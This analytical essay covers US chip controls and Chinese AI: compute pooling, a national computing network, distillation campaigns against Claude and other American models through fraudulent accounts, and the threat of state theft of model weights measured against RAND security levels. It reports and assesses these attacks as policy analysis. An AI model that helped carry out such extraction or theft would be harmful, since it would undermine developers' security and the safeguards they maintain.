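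Rented chips matter more for training than their share of total compute suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts them at a third of the compute that China can use for the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

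So far the rule has mainly stopped new capacity:

- Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.
- At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia.
- Alibaba said it might cut its long-term target for data centres.
- Tencent said the next generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer.

Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so many of the rented chips may still be running. In the same report, a person familiar with Moonshot says the gap between its big releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was already behind schedule a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly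 explain all of that delay, although one source expected the rule to push the release into 2027.

Chinese labs were short of compute before the rule too. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting use of the next version. DeepSeek began restricting its chatbot in mid-November to free up chips for training.

The rule's effect on China depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks will delay China's most advanced compute by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by five or six months. But the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, which looks like an oversight, and it exempts chips used only for recommendation systems. That exemption could matter a great deal in Johor. The operator of the two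 largest sites there gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, and ByteDance could seek the exemption by saying that it uses the chips only to recommend videos.

The rule also tightened checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. If the pause lasts, Chinese companies that design their own AI chips will have to compete with Huawei for production capacity at Chinese factories.

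### What pooling would give China

A secure national project couldn't use the million rented chips, which are in foreign buildings and subject to American rules. If it took half of the other 3.6 million, as in AI 2027, it would have 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

For comparison, ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic, a leading American developer, was using roughly 1.2 million at the end of 2025. By pooling half its chips, China could have a project with 50 per cent more compute than Anthropic had a year earlier.

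American developers have grown since then. If Anthropic kept its share as the world's stock of chips grew from 20 million to 43 million, it would now have about 2.6 million. The table multiplies the 3.6 million chips in China by the shares in AI 2027 and by the two-thirds share in the later reply to its critics.

| Share pooled | Pooled compute | Compared with Anthropic at the end of 2025 | Compared with Anthropic at the end of 2026, if its share held |
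|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the scenario's single site, February 2027) | 1.4 million | 120% | 56% |
| 50% (the whole project, end of 2026) | 1.8 million | 150% | 70% |
| 60% (the site, August 2027) | 2.2 million | 180% | 84% |
| Two-thirds (the later reply) | 2.4 million | 200% | 93% |

So China has enough compute for a project in the same class as a leading American lab, though probably not the largest. AI Futures Project estimated Google's share at about 15 per cent, which would now be 6.5 million, over three times the 1.8 million. On current numbers, even if China pooled two-thirds of its compute, the project would have less than 6 per cent of the world total, not the 10 per cent given in the later reply.

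Those figures assume that any chip would be available to the project. Many are already in use serving China's generative AI users, who numbered 602 million at the end of 2025. Others are in clusters too small to be of much use for training. ChinaTalk's November figures imply that about 2.4 million H100-equivalents in China are in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, so a project with 1.8 million would need three-quarters of them.

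Even China's big data centres are small by American standards. One of the largest, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has installed many of its newest chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China would need about 14 sites of that size to match Colossus 2.

### A shared network is not a merged project

When people say China is pooling its compute, they are mostly describing a network through which many users can rent capacity from many owners, with no common plan for what to train.

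China's main planning agency launched the National Integrated Computing Power Network in 2021, partly to move computing work to western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. The network includes the China Computing Net, led by the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei. It joins different kinds of chips into one system, which helps a country that must use whatever chips it can get. The laboratory's machines also helped Huawei develop its PanGu language models. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* quotes the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, predicting that people will buy computing power as they buy electricity, without caring where it comes from. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) reports that officials were still making the same comparison in July 2026, when they presented the computing network as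 an effort that would take decades.

The network controls very little of China's compute so far. According to the official report for 2025, its trial platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities but could assign work to only 110,000 petaflops, or 7 per cent of the national total. That averages about 100 petaflops per facility, roughly the capacity of 100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Scattered clusters of a hundred H100s can run finished models for customers or do small research jobs. They are much less useful for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and one slow connection can delay the whole run. Developers can spread training over distant sites, but this is harder, especially with a mixture of chip types.

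China's planning agency is drafting a blueprint for a much bigger network, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, which cites Bloomberg. Beijing would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres, mostly run by state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom, and link scattered sites into one system by 2028. At least 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese.

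The plan comes to 400 billion yuan a year. Alibaba alone invested 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). That is a rate of about 200 billion yuan a year, half that of the planned national network, though Alibaba spends some of the money on other things or abroad.

The network may also struggle to find enough chips. If half the budget went on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for one of Huawei's newest, it would buy 7.4 million chips. That is about 1.5 million a year, Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. If Huawei's output doesn't grow much, the state network can fill its data centres only by taking chips that private companies also want. Pooling could then happen gradually, without anyone ordering a merger, because the state would get chips before private companies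 did.

### Subsidies and orders about what to buy

China also subsidises AI, and much of that money spreads compute across many companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes vouchers that reduce the cost of computing power, an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, and state-backed laboratories set up by local governments. Vouchers help more companies train their own models, while a national project would need fewer companies training fewer, larger models.

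RAND thinks private companies have driven most of China's growth in AI, with help from the state. It says the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies is one of the wasteful parts of Chinese industrial policy. Someone in Beijing could see that as a reason to pool all the chips, but it is also a reason to doubt that officials would use them well.

Orders about which chips to buy give the state more direct control. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* cites a Reuters report that new data centres with state funding may not use foreign AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete must remove any they have installed. Reuters' sources weren't sure whether the order applied nationwide, but it could affect many data centres, since most in China have had some state money. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take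 nearly 90 per cent of the domestic market this year, up from 45 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

These orders govern whose chips companies use, but not what they use them for. They may even make pooling harder in the short run, because Nvidia's replacements come from Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and several others, each with its own designs.

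In February, Beijing was exploring a state-run national cloud, which would be closer to real pooling. According to Rosa & Roubini (2026), it would gather computing capacity and allocate it. The state could then decide who gets to train a large model, or the cloud could end up renting capacity to anyone who pays, as the existing network does. Officials were also tightening approvals for new data centres and requiring operators to keep their machines busy.

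### Would a merger make sense for Beijing?

One argument for pooling compute is that it would reduce duplication. If five companies each use a fifth of the country's best chips to train similar models, none of them may be able to match the leading American lab, and four of the training runs are largely wasted. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and a delegate to China's political advisory body, complained in 2024 that a "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing resources too thinly. He wanted the state to organise teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The field has since become more crowded. China had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, though many are applications built on someone else's model.

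The November rule strengthens this argument. An analyst at Maybank, quoted in The Straits Times, expects fierce competition for domestic compute, with Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba best placed to win because they invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals. Moonshot, which made one of China's best models, might prefer joining a state project with plenty of chips to depending on Alibaba.

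The weapons programme is a poor precedent in one important way, because the Chinese state was the only customer for a nuclear bomb and had no private industry to break up. Today the chips, researchers and users belong to companies that compete hard with one another. Alibaba designs chips, runs data centres and trains its own Qwen models, and it released a new flagship the same week the American rule appeared. Taking half its compute would damage a business that Beijing also wants to succeed. MERICS warned in 2024 that China might find it hard to combine state direction with market-led innovation.

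Chinese companies already get part of the benefit of a merger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that most of them publish the weights of their best models, so a rival can study a new model and build on it within days. A real merger would provide more chips for each training run and reduce duplicated work, but it would increase the sharing of ideas less than the merger in AI 2027 does.

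Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it isn't about to pool its compute. If the chips in Hong Kong were put in one place, there would be six times as many as in the largest American training run that CSIS mentioned, and half as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A government about to start a crash programme would want them. Leaving them there is consistent with Beijing caring more about building up its chip industry over the next ten years than about how good its best model is next year.

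Companies don't seem to expect a merger either. The Wall Street Journal reports that, since the rule came out, some have been looking for ways to rent data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties.

For now, China's compute is still mostly split among rival private companies. This could change quickly if China's leaders came to see AGI as urgent, because they already have most of the powers they would need to pool it. They approve data centres, control what comes through customs, and own the telecoms companies that would run the new network.

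### Signs of a real merger

| | AI 2027, late 2026 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Over 80% go to one site | Many buyers compete for them |
| Compute under one plan | Almost 50% | 7% available to the national platform at the end of 2025 |
| Flagship models | Companies share the work | Companies release their own |
| Leading researchers | Join one collective | Work for rival companies |
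| American chips | China takes what it can get | 600,000 H200s wait in Hong Kong |

The earliest sign of pooling would probably be where new chips go, since a government can redirect deliveries without seizing chips already in use. But pooling this way would be slow. Eighty per cent of Huawei's 2026 output is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, so at that rate a project would need two and a half years to reach 1.8 million. To move faster, the government would have to seize existing clusters or let in the H200s. If customs suddenly released all 600,000 H200s to one buyer, that would be stronger evidence of a merger than speeches about a national grid.

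China might be able to hide the buildings. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 1.8 million of them would draw about 1.3 gigawatts before counting servers and cooling, and Huawei's chips would probably need more. That is a huge load, but China could divide it among several sites or put it next to a dam, as CSIS suggested.

The effect on the companies would be much harder to hide. If Beijing took half the country's AI compute, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would have to ration their services at about the same time, and their investors would ask why. Well-known researchers would stop publishing or change employers together. Several companies would miss their usual release dates, and the next big model might come from an unknown organisation or not appear in public. A chip shortage can also cause rationing and late releases, as it has at DeepSeek and Moonshot this year, so those signs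 are weak evidence of pooling unless the missing compute turns up somewhere else.

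## Would China steal model weights, and how much would they help?

Pooling would give a Chinese project more chips, but its researchers would still be working with Chinese models. In AI 2027, China gets round this by stealing the weights of the leading American model. In 2026, American companies, including Anthropic, have accused Chinese companies of training models on answers from American ones. This doesn't involve taking the weights, although headlines often call it stealing too. The figures Anthropic has disclosed this year add up to more than 200 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its Claude models, mostly through fake accounts.

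### Weights, ideas, outputs and chips

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, even if the company has never released it, but needs chips to run it. Research ideas about how to build models are easier to steal, because a spy can pass on many of them in conversation, while Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the weights as a file of several terabytes on a highly secure server. Distillation copies a model using only its answers, so it works only on models that a lab can use. Smuggling brings in chips and doesn't involve copying American models.

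Denying China chips encourages smuggling most directly, since a company that can buy chips legally has little reason to smuggle them. It also makes distillation more attractive, because American chips generate the answers a Chinese lab trains on, and good answers reduce the number of experiments the lab has to run itself. But training on those answers takes chips too. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so very tight controls might ultimately reduce distillation.

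Stolen ideas help a country get more out of each chip, which matters more when chips are scarce. But companies with plenty of chips also want their rivals' ideas, so denying a country chips probably has less effect on how much it wants to steal ideas.

Denying China chips could either strengthen or weaken its incentive to steal model weights. Stealing a model saves the compute needed to train it, which matters most to a country that is short of compute. But that country can also run fewer copies of the stolen model, so denial makes theft more tempting up to a point, and past that point makes the stolen model less useful.

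### Can a determined state get the weights?

The argument for expecting China to steal weights has four premises:

- The best models are American, closed, and ahead of China's.
- A model's weights are a file, and people can copy files.
- American developers can't keep out a determined state.
- Beijing would think the gain worth the American reaction.

The best American models are closed. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and the public can't use its successor, Mythos 5, either. The best American models are also ahead of China's, though apparently by months rather than years.

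Model weights can in principle be copied, but the files are large and slow to send. In AI 2027, a later model called Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, which would take about three months to send at 10 megabits per second. A slow connection therefore helps protect the weights. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that someone could steal and misuse weights without anyone noticing, because copying them leaves the original in place.

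The usual yardstick for security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report from 2024 in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and defined five security levels. Roughly, each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
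| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | States in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

If China's leaders ordered the theft of a particular model, the developer would need Security Level 5 (SL5) to protect it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes attackers at this level as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. This is the first version of the standard, so engineers were probably still working out the requirements in 2026, and it's unlikely that any company already met them.

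Outsiders can't easily check how secure each company is. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers' current security levels aren't stated publicly, so she relies on her own estimate. She adds that some weights are still on researchers' own machines, though she expects developers to keep them inside data centres in future.

AI 2027 guessed that the leading company would be at SL2 in early 2026 and SL3 by the middle of the year, with protection against states "barely on the horizon". In the story, about 5 per cent of the company's staff work on security, but they mostly can't introduce rules that would slow down research. That is believable when companies are only a couple of months apart. But this is a forecast, and a company could have better security without telling anyone.

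The accusations that American companies and agencies made against Chinese labs in 2026, described below, concern model outputs, and none involves a state copying a leading developer's weights. This is only weak evidence against theft, because a victim might not know its weights had been stolen, or might tell only its government, as the company in AI 2027 does.

### Distillation on a large scale

Chinese labs have found a cheaper way to get some of what stolen weights would give them, by training their own models on the outputs of American ones. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek,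 Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives the figures below for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The figures for Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and Xiaomi come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic counted over different periods, so daily averages make the labs easier to compare.

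| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Publicity doesn't seem to have deterred Alibaba. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic had already accused people linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). If both figures are complete, the average rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day in that period to about 2.2 million a day for the rest of June and July. The increase would be smaller if Anthropic traced more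 of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter.

Chinese companies got more than training data from Claude. Anthropic says Alibaba used it to build tools for its own AI research. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, apparently without telling the customers. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Anthropic treats the practice mainly as a way to collect data, but it also frees up chips, because Moonshot's own overstretched chips don't have to process the requests that Claude answers.

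The American government joined in on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that the government knew is a much weaker claim than saying that it directed the companies, and it fits companies acting for commercial reasons while officials let them. The agencies say DeepSeek wanted to reduce its compute and research costs, which supports the idea that scarce chips encourage distillation. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

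A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations against Chinese AI firms groundless and described distillation as a common way for models to learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson said some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary business, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

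The charge of double standards has some merit. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to OpenAI statements cited in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* (2026). Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and objects to the fraud and the scale. In its reply, as Xinhua reports it, the ministry defends distillation in general and doesn't address the fake accounts. Musk's admission also shows that a company doesn't need to be short of chips to want a rival's outputs, since xAI has some of the largest data centres in the world.

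The accusers are competitors or want tougher policies, and outsiders can't see the account data. The agencies' report lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the list. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, but EconoTimes points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has measured how much Chinese AI depends on it.

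Distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic said in October that early results showed its new safeguards cutting the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes. That is the company's own assessment, and the labs have found ways round its defences before.

### What a thief short of chips would gain

A Chinese lab with working accounts can already ask Claude, which runs on American chips, to write code or plan experiments. Stealing Claude's weights would free the lab from bans and usage limits and let it modify the model as it liked, but it would have to run the model on its own chips. Stolen weights would help much more if the model were unreleased, because the lab couldn't use it through an account.

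AI 2027 gives enough detail to estimate how a chip shortage would limit someone who stole a model. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 per cent of its compute and uses the rest for experiments, training and other work. The table assumes that a thief runs the same number of copies of Agent-3 and uses chips as efficiently as OpenBrain. Its last column is based on the three weeks OpenBrain takes to train the next model, Agent-4, on a large part of its cluster. That column also assumes that the thief can spare the same share of its chips for training.

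| Thief's compute, as a share of the leader's | Share of the thief's compute taken up by the copies | Compute left over, compared with the leader's | Time to train the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 47% | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 30% | 15% | 15 weeks |
| 10% | 60% | 4% | 30 weeks |

A thief with half the leader's compute can run as many automated researchers as the leader, but they have to wait twice as long to test their ideas. With a tenth of the compute, the thief has to choose between running researchers and running their experiments, so it would sensibly run fewer copies than the table assumes. The training time in the bottom row is probably too short, because running the assumed number of copies leaves the thief only 40 per cent of its chips for everything else.

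In AI 2027, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute when it steals Agent-2. A single real company would have a smaller share of its victim's compute. By AI Futures Project's compute estimates, DeepSeek would be in the bottom two rows of the table if it stole from OpenAI. Theft therefore makes much more sense for a government that has pooled its chips, or is about to.

Six months after the theft, even DeepCent is moving at only half OpenBrain's pace. Its shortage of compute can't explain the whole difference, because it is using a descendant of Agent-2 while OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3. From then on, DeepCent has to train its own models.

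Stealing weights gives the thief a one-time jump, after which the gap grows again. A thief that draws level with the leader and then moves at half its pace will be three months behind after six months, and six months behind after a year. AI 2027 has DeepCent two months behind six months after the theft, which is close to that estimate, though a spy was still sending it ideas for part of that time. Without the theft, DeepCent would be even further behind. But China would need to steal repeatedly to stay level, and each theft gives the victim a reason to improve its security.

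### Would it be worth it to Beijing?

The strongest reason to doubt that China would steal model weights is that its own models are already close to American ones. In May, Anthropic, which has a stake in the question, estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned on 30 September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, though that is only one skill. If Anthropic meant Mythos Preview, which its partners received in April, Z.ai took less than six months to catch up at hacking.

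Distillation probably shortens the lag. By mid-2026 Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The three agencies also say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot was training on Fable 5's data within weeks of its release. If China can get this much through fake accounts, it has less reason to risk its best spies to steal the weights.

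A model may be months old when it is released, though, so the gap to the models inside American companies could be larger. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the real gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something about as good as R1 well before o1's release. In their story, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, so a comparison of public models would leave it out.

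Anthropic says Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private. Judging China by its best open model may therefore make it look further behind than it is.

Holding a model back also doesn't stop others from catching up with it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, yet it says a Chinese model now rivals Mythos in one of its most dangerous skills. This may be partly because reasoning carries over from one subject to another. In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a leading one could gain hacking ability even when the answers it was trained on contained little about hacking.

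A lead of a few months is worth more when AI has automated more of AI research. In AI 2027, a country whose own models already sped up its algorithmic progress by 30 per cent would gain only about 15 per cent by stealing Agent-1, which gives a 50 per cent speed-up (1.5 divided by 1.3 is about 1.15). By August 2027, closing the two-month gap could make DeepCent's research up to 2.5 times faster if it had the compute. A patient government would wait until a moment like that to steal the weights, especially if it expected only one chance, but the company that owned them would have more reason to guard them by then.

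The US would also react much more strongly to weight theft than to distillation. Chinese labs have faced bans, warnings and threats of sanctions over distillation, which China's Commerce Ministry can describe as normal business. It couldn't say that about a state operation to copy a company's most valuable file. In AI 2027, the US president responds to the theft with cyberattacks. A real theft could also have wrecked the AI talks that the two heads of state had agreed to hold, which the ministry mentioned in its statement rejecting the distillation accusations.

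Beijing now has a motive to steal weights but also has easier options, some of which American policy is closing off. If companies block distillation and keep their best models private, theft becomes one of the few ways left to get those models' abilities. The November rule on remote access partly offsets this incentive, because it leaves Chinese labs with fewer chips to run a stolen model. The rule would have little effect on a state project using chips inside China. Such a project would have the most use for stolen weights, but Beijing doesn't seem to be preparing one.

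## Would China race harder towards AGI?

Racing here means spending money and taking risks to reach AGI or superintelligence first. A government can race without a national project, for example by paying several rival labs to reach AGI before the Americans do and exempting them from safety checks that slow them down. In AI 2027, China starts racing in mid-2026, when hawks win over the General Secretary. Aschenbrenner expected a similar shift once AI was earning enormous revenues.

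Chip self-reliance and AI deployment are easy to mistake for racing towards AGI. Self-reliance means that China makes the chips it now buys, smuggles or rents. Deployment means using existing AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Denial encourages both, even if nobody in Beijing cares about AGI. China would have good reason to make its own chips if it couldn't count on buying them, and to get more out of smaller models if it couldn't train the biggest ones.

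Racing towards AGI competes for chips with serving customers and with building up the domestic chip industry. Chips used to serve customers can't train the next model at the same time. A government that wants its companies to depend on domestic chips may have to accept weaker models for years, as Beijing apparently did when it turned down the H200s. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to whether China is racing. The planned two-trillion-yuan data-centre network could serve any of these aims, depending on what runs in it.

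### How denial could start a race

Chinese officials could easily find evidence of hostile intent behind the chip controls. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the controls grew out of a general idea about limiting access to compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022, supporters of this idea narrowed their focus to China. American policymakers also came to believe that the first country with AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly meaning a lead too large for any rival to resist. If Chinese leaders come to share that belief, they will see the controls as a threat to their country's independence.

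Some American proposals would alarm China's leaders more. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the "entente strategy" in a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping important chips from their rivals. Authoritarian governments could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. The Communist Party would have to choose between giving up power and risking defeat, and it would accept a lot of expense and danger to avoid that choice.

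Denying China chips could also weaken the people there who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Anyone in Beijing who recommends caution has to explain why the Americans would wait for China, and each new chip rule makes that harder.

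This could happen even if the Americans don't intend to use AGI against China, since Beijing only has to believe that they might. The Cairo Review essay calls the arms race an apparently self-fulfilling prophecy. But its examples of Chinese strength, DeepSeek's rise and Huawei's attempt to rebuild the country's chip supply chain, don't show that the government has decided to reach AGI first. DeepSeek is a private company with its own ambitions, and Huawei's effort is aimed at self-reliance. The essay even says that officials in Beijing know about the idea of decisive advantage but probably haven't thought through what it implies.

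### What Beijing says it wants

In 2017, well before the chip controls, China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can lead in AI without being first to AGI, and the government's more recent plans are mostly about applications.

China's main AI plan is the AI+ initiative of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. The State Council wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027, a target that Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls vague and hard to measure. According to Transformer, the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

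In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China's government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that overtakes humanity.

China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the *People's Daily*, the state newspaper. The comparison suggests that officials may care more about using AI widely than about developing it first, since a country gets most of the benefit of electricity by using it widely and gains little from having generated it a few months before anyone else. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

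The absence of AGI from AI+ is weak evidence that China isn't racing towards it, because a plan for spreading applications wouldn't need to mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan is better evidence, since it covers far more of what the state wants to achieve, and AGI appears in it as something to explore. A Chinese government that was racing might keep quiet about it, as Harithas's imaginary planner would. But it would still have to give its labs an unusual number of chips, and so far there is little sign of that.

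### What the companies want, and what they can afford

Some Chinese developers want to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said so, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, repeated the commitment in a memo to employees in July 2026, according to Rhodium Group. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, up from a little over 2 trillion in its largest current models.

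Transformer argues that these ambitions aren't backed by enough money, noting that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison overstates the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba invested more than $7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though not all of it in AI. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies spent about four times as much as Chinese ones on AI chips in 2025, which is a fairer comparison but still leaves China well short of what an all-out race would require.

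Many Chinese researchers also doubt that AGI will come from ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, some work that looks like deployment, such as filling factories with robots and collecting data from them, is also AGI research, and counting only big training runs would miss it.

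Rhodium Group concludes that the chip controls have pushed China towards competing on deployment, although China hasn't given up on the most advanced models. Chinese companies offer cheap models that are nearly as good as the best American ones, and publish the weights so that customers can adapt them. These models suit buyers who have few chips of their own, and China can combine them with its strengths in electronics, robots and wireless networks. This is close to the second of Anthropic's two scenarios, but in Rhodium's account China turns to deployment partly because the controls do limit its compute.

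That limit also means China could care much more about AGI and still move no faster towards it. Suppose Chinese labs use 40 per cent of the country's AI compute to develop new models and 60 per cent to serve users. If new controls remove a fifth of the total, the labs would have to raise the share for development to 50 per cent to maintain the same pace, which would cut the compute left for users by a third.

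After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Alibaba and Tencent warned of possible cutbacks and delays. These first reactions look more like a slowdown than a faster push towards AGI. The Chinese government hasn't announced a crash programme, though a few weeks is too short to rule one out.

### Did the controls cause the effort?

We can't tell from Chinese AI investment after the first chip controls, by itself, whether denial makes China race harder. The United States introduced those controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Chinese companies would almost certainly have spent more on AI after ChatGPT even without the controls. American companies, which faced no controls, increased their spending enormously over the same period. Showing that denial made China race would require evidence of Chinese spending on AGI beyond what ChatGPT and ordinary competition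 would explain.

Much of the rest was already planned. The government set its goal for 2030 five years before the controls, and it began the national computing network in 2021. Sheehan sees AI+ as closely matching how Chinese leaders imagined the technology six years earlier. The controls probably influenced how China pursued these aims. They gave companies a reason to design models that need less computing power, and they strengthened the case for buying Huawei's chips. So there is fairly good evidence that denial speeds up self-reliance and deployment, but poor evidence that it has set off a state race to AGI.

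### How Chinese readers met AI 2027

The Chinese response to AI 2027 offers a little evidence of how far the idea of a race had spread by April 2025. The first Chinese accounts appeared within a day of publication. One ran on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and on The Paper, a well-known news outlet that operates under state regulation. That account's timeline runs from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to the last months of human control in December 2027. It leaves out China entirely, including DeepCent, the stolen model and the rivalry with the United States.

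Others made similar cuts. A writer on Tencent News dropped the geopolitics but kept the line about China fully waking up in mid-2026, joking that it had woken up ahead of schedule. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, stopping before the part about a race with China. Another Bilibili presenter included most of the early Chinese plot but skipped the pro-democracy protests at the end of the second ending.

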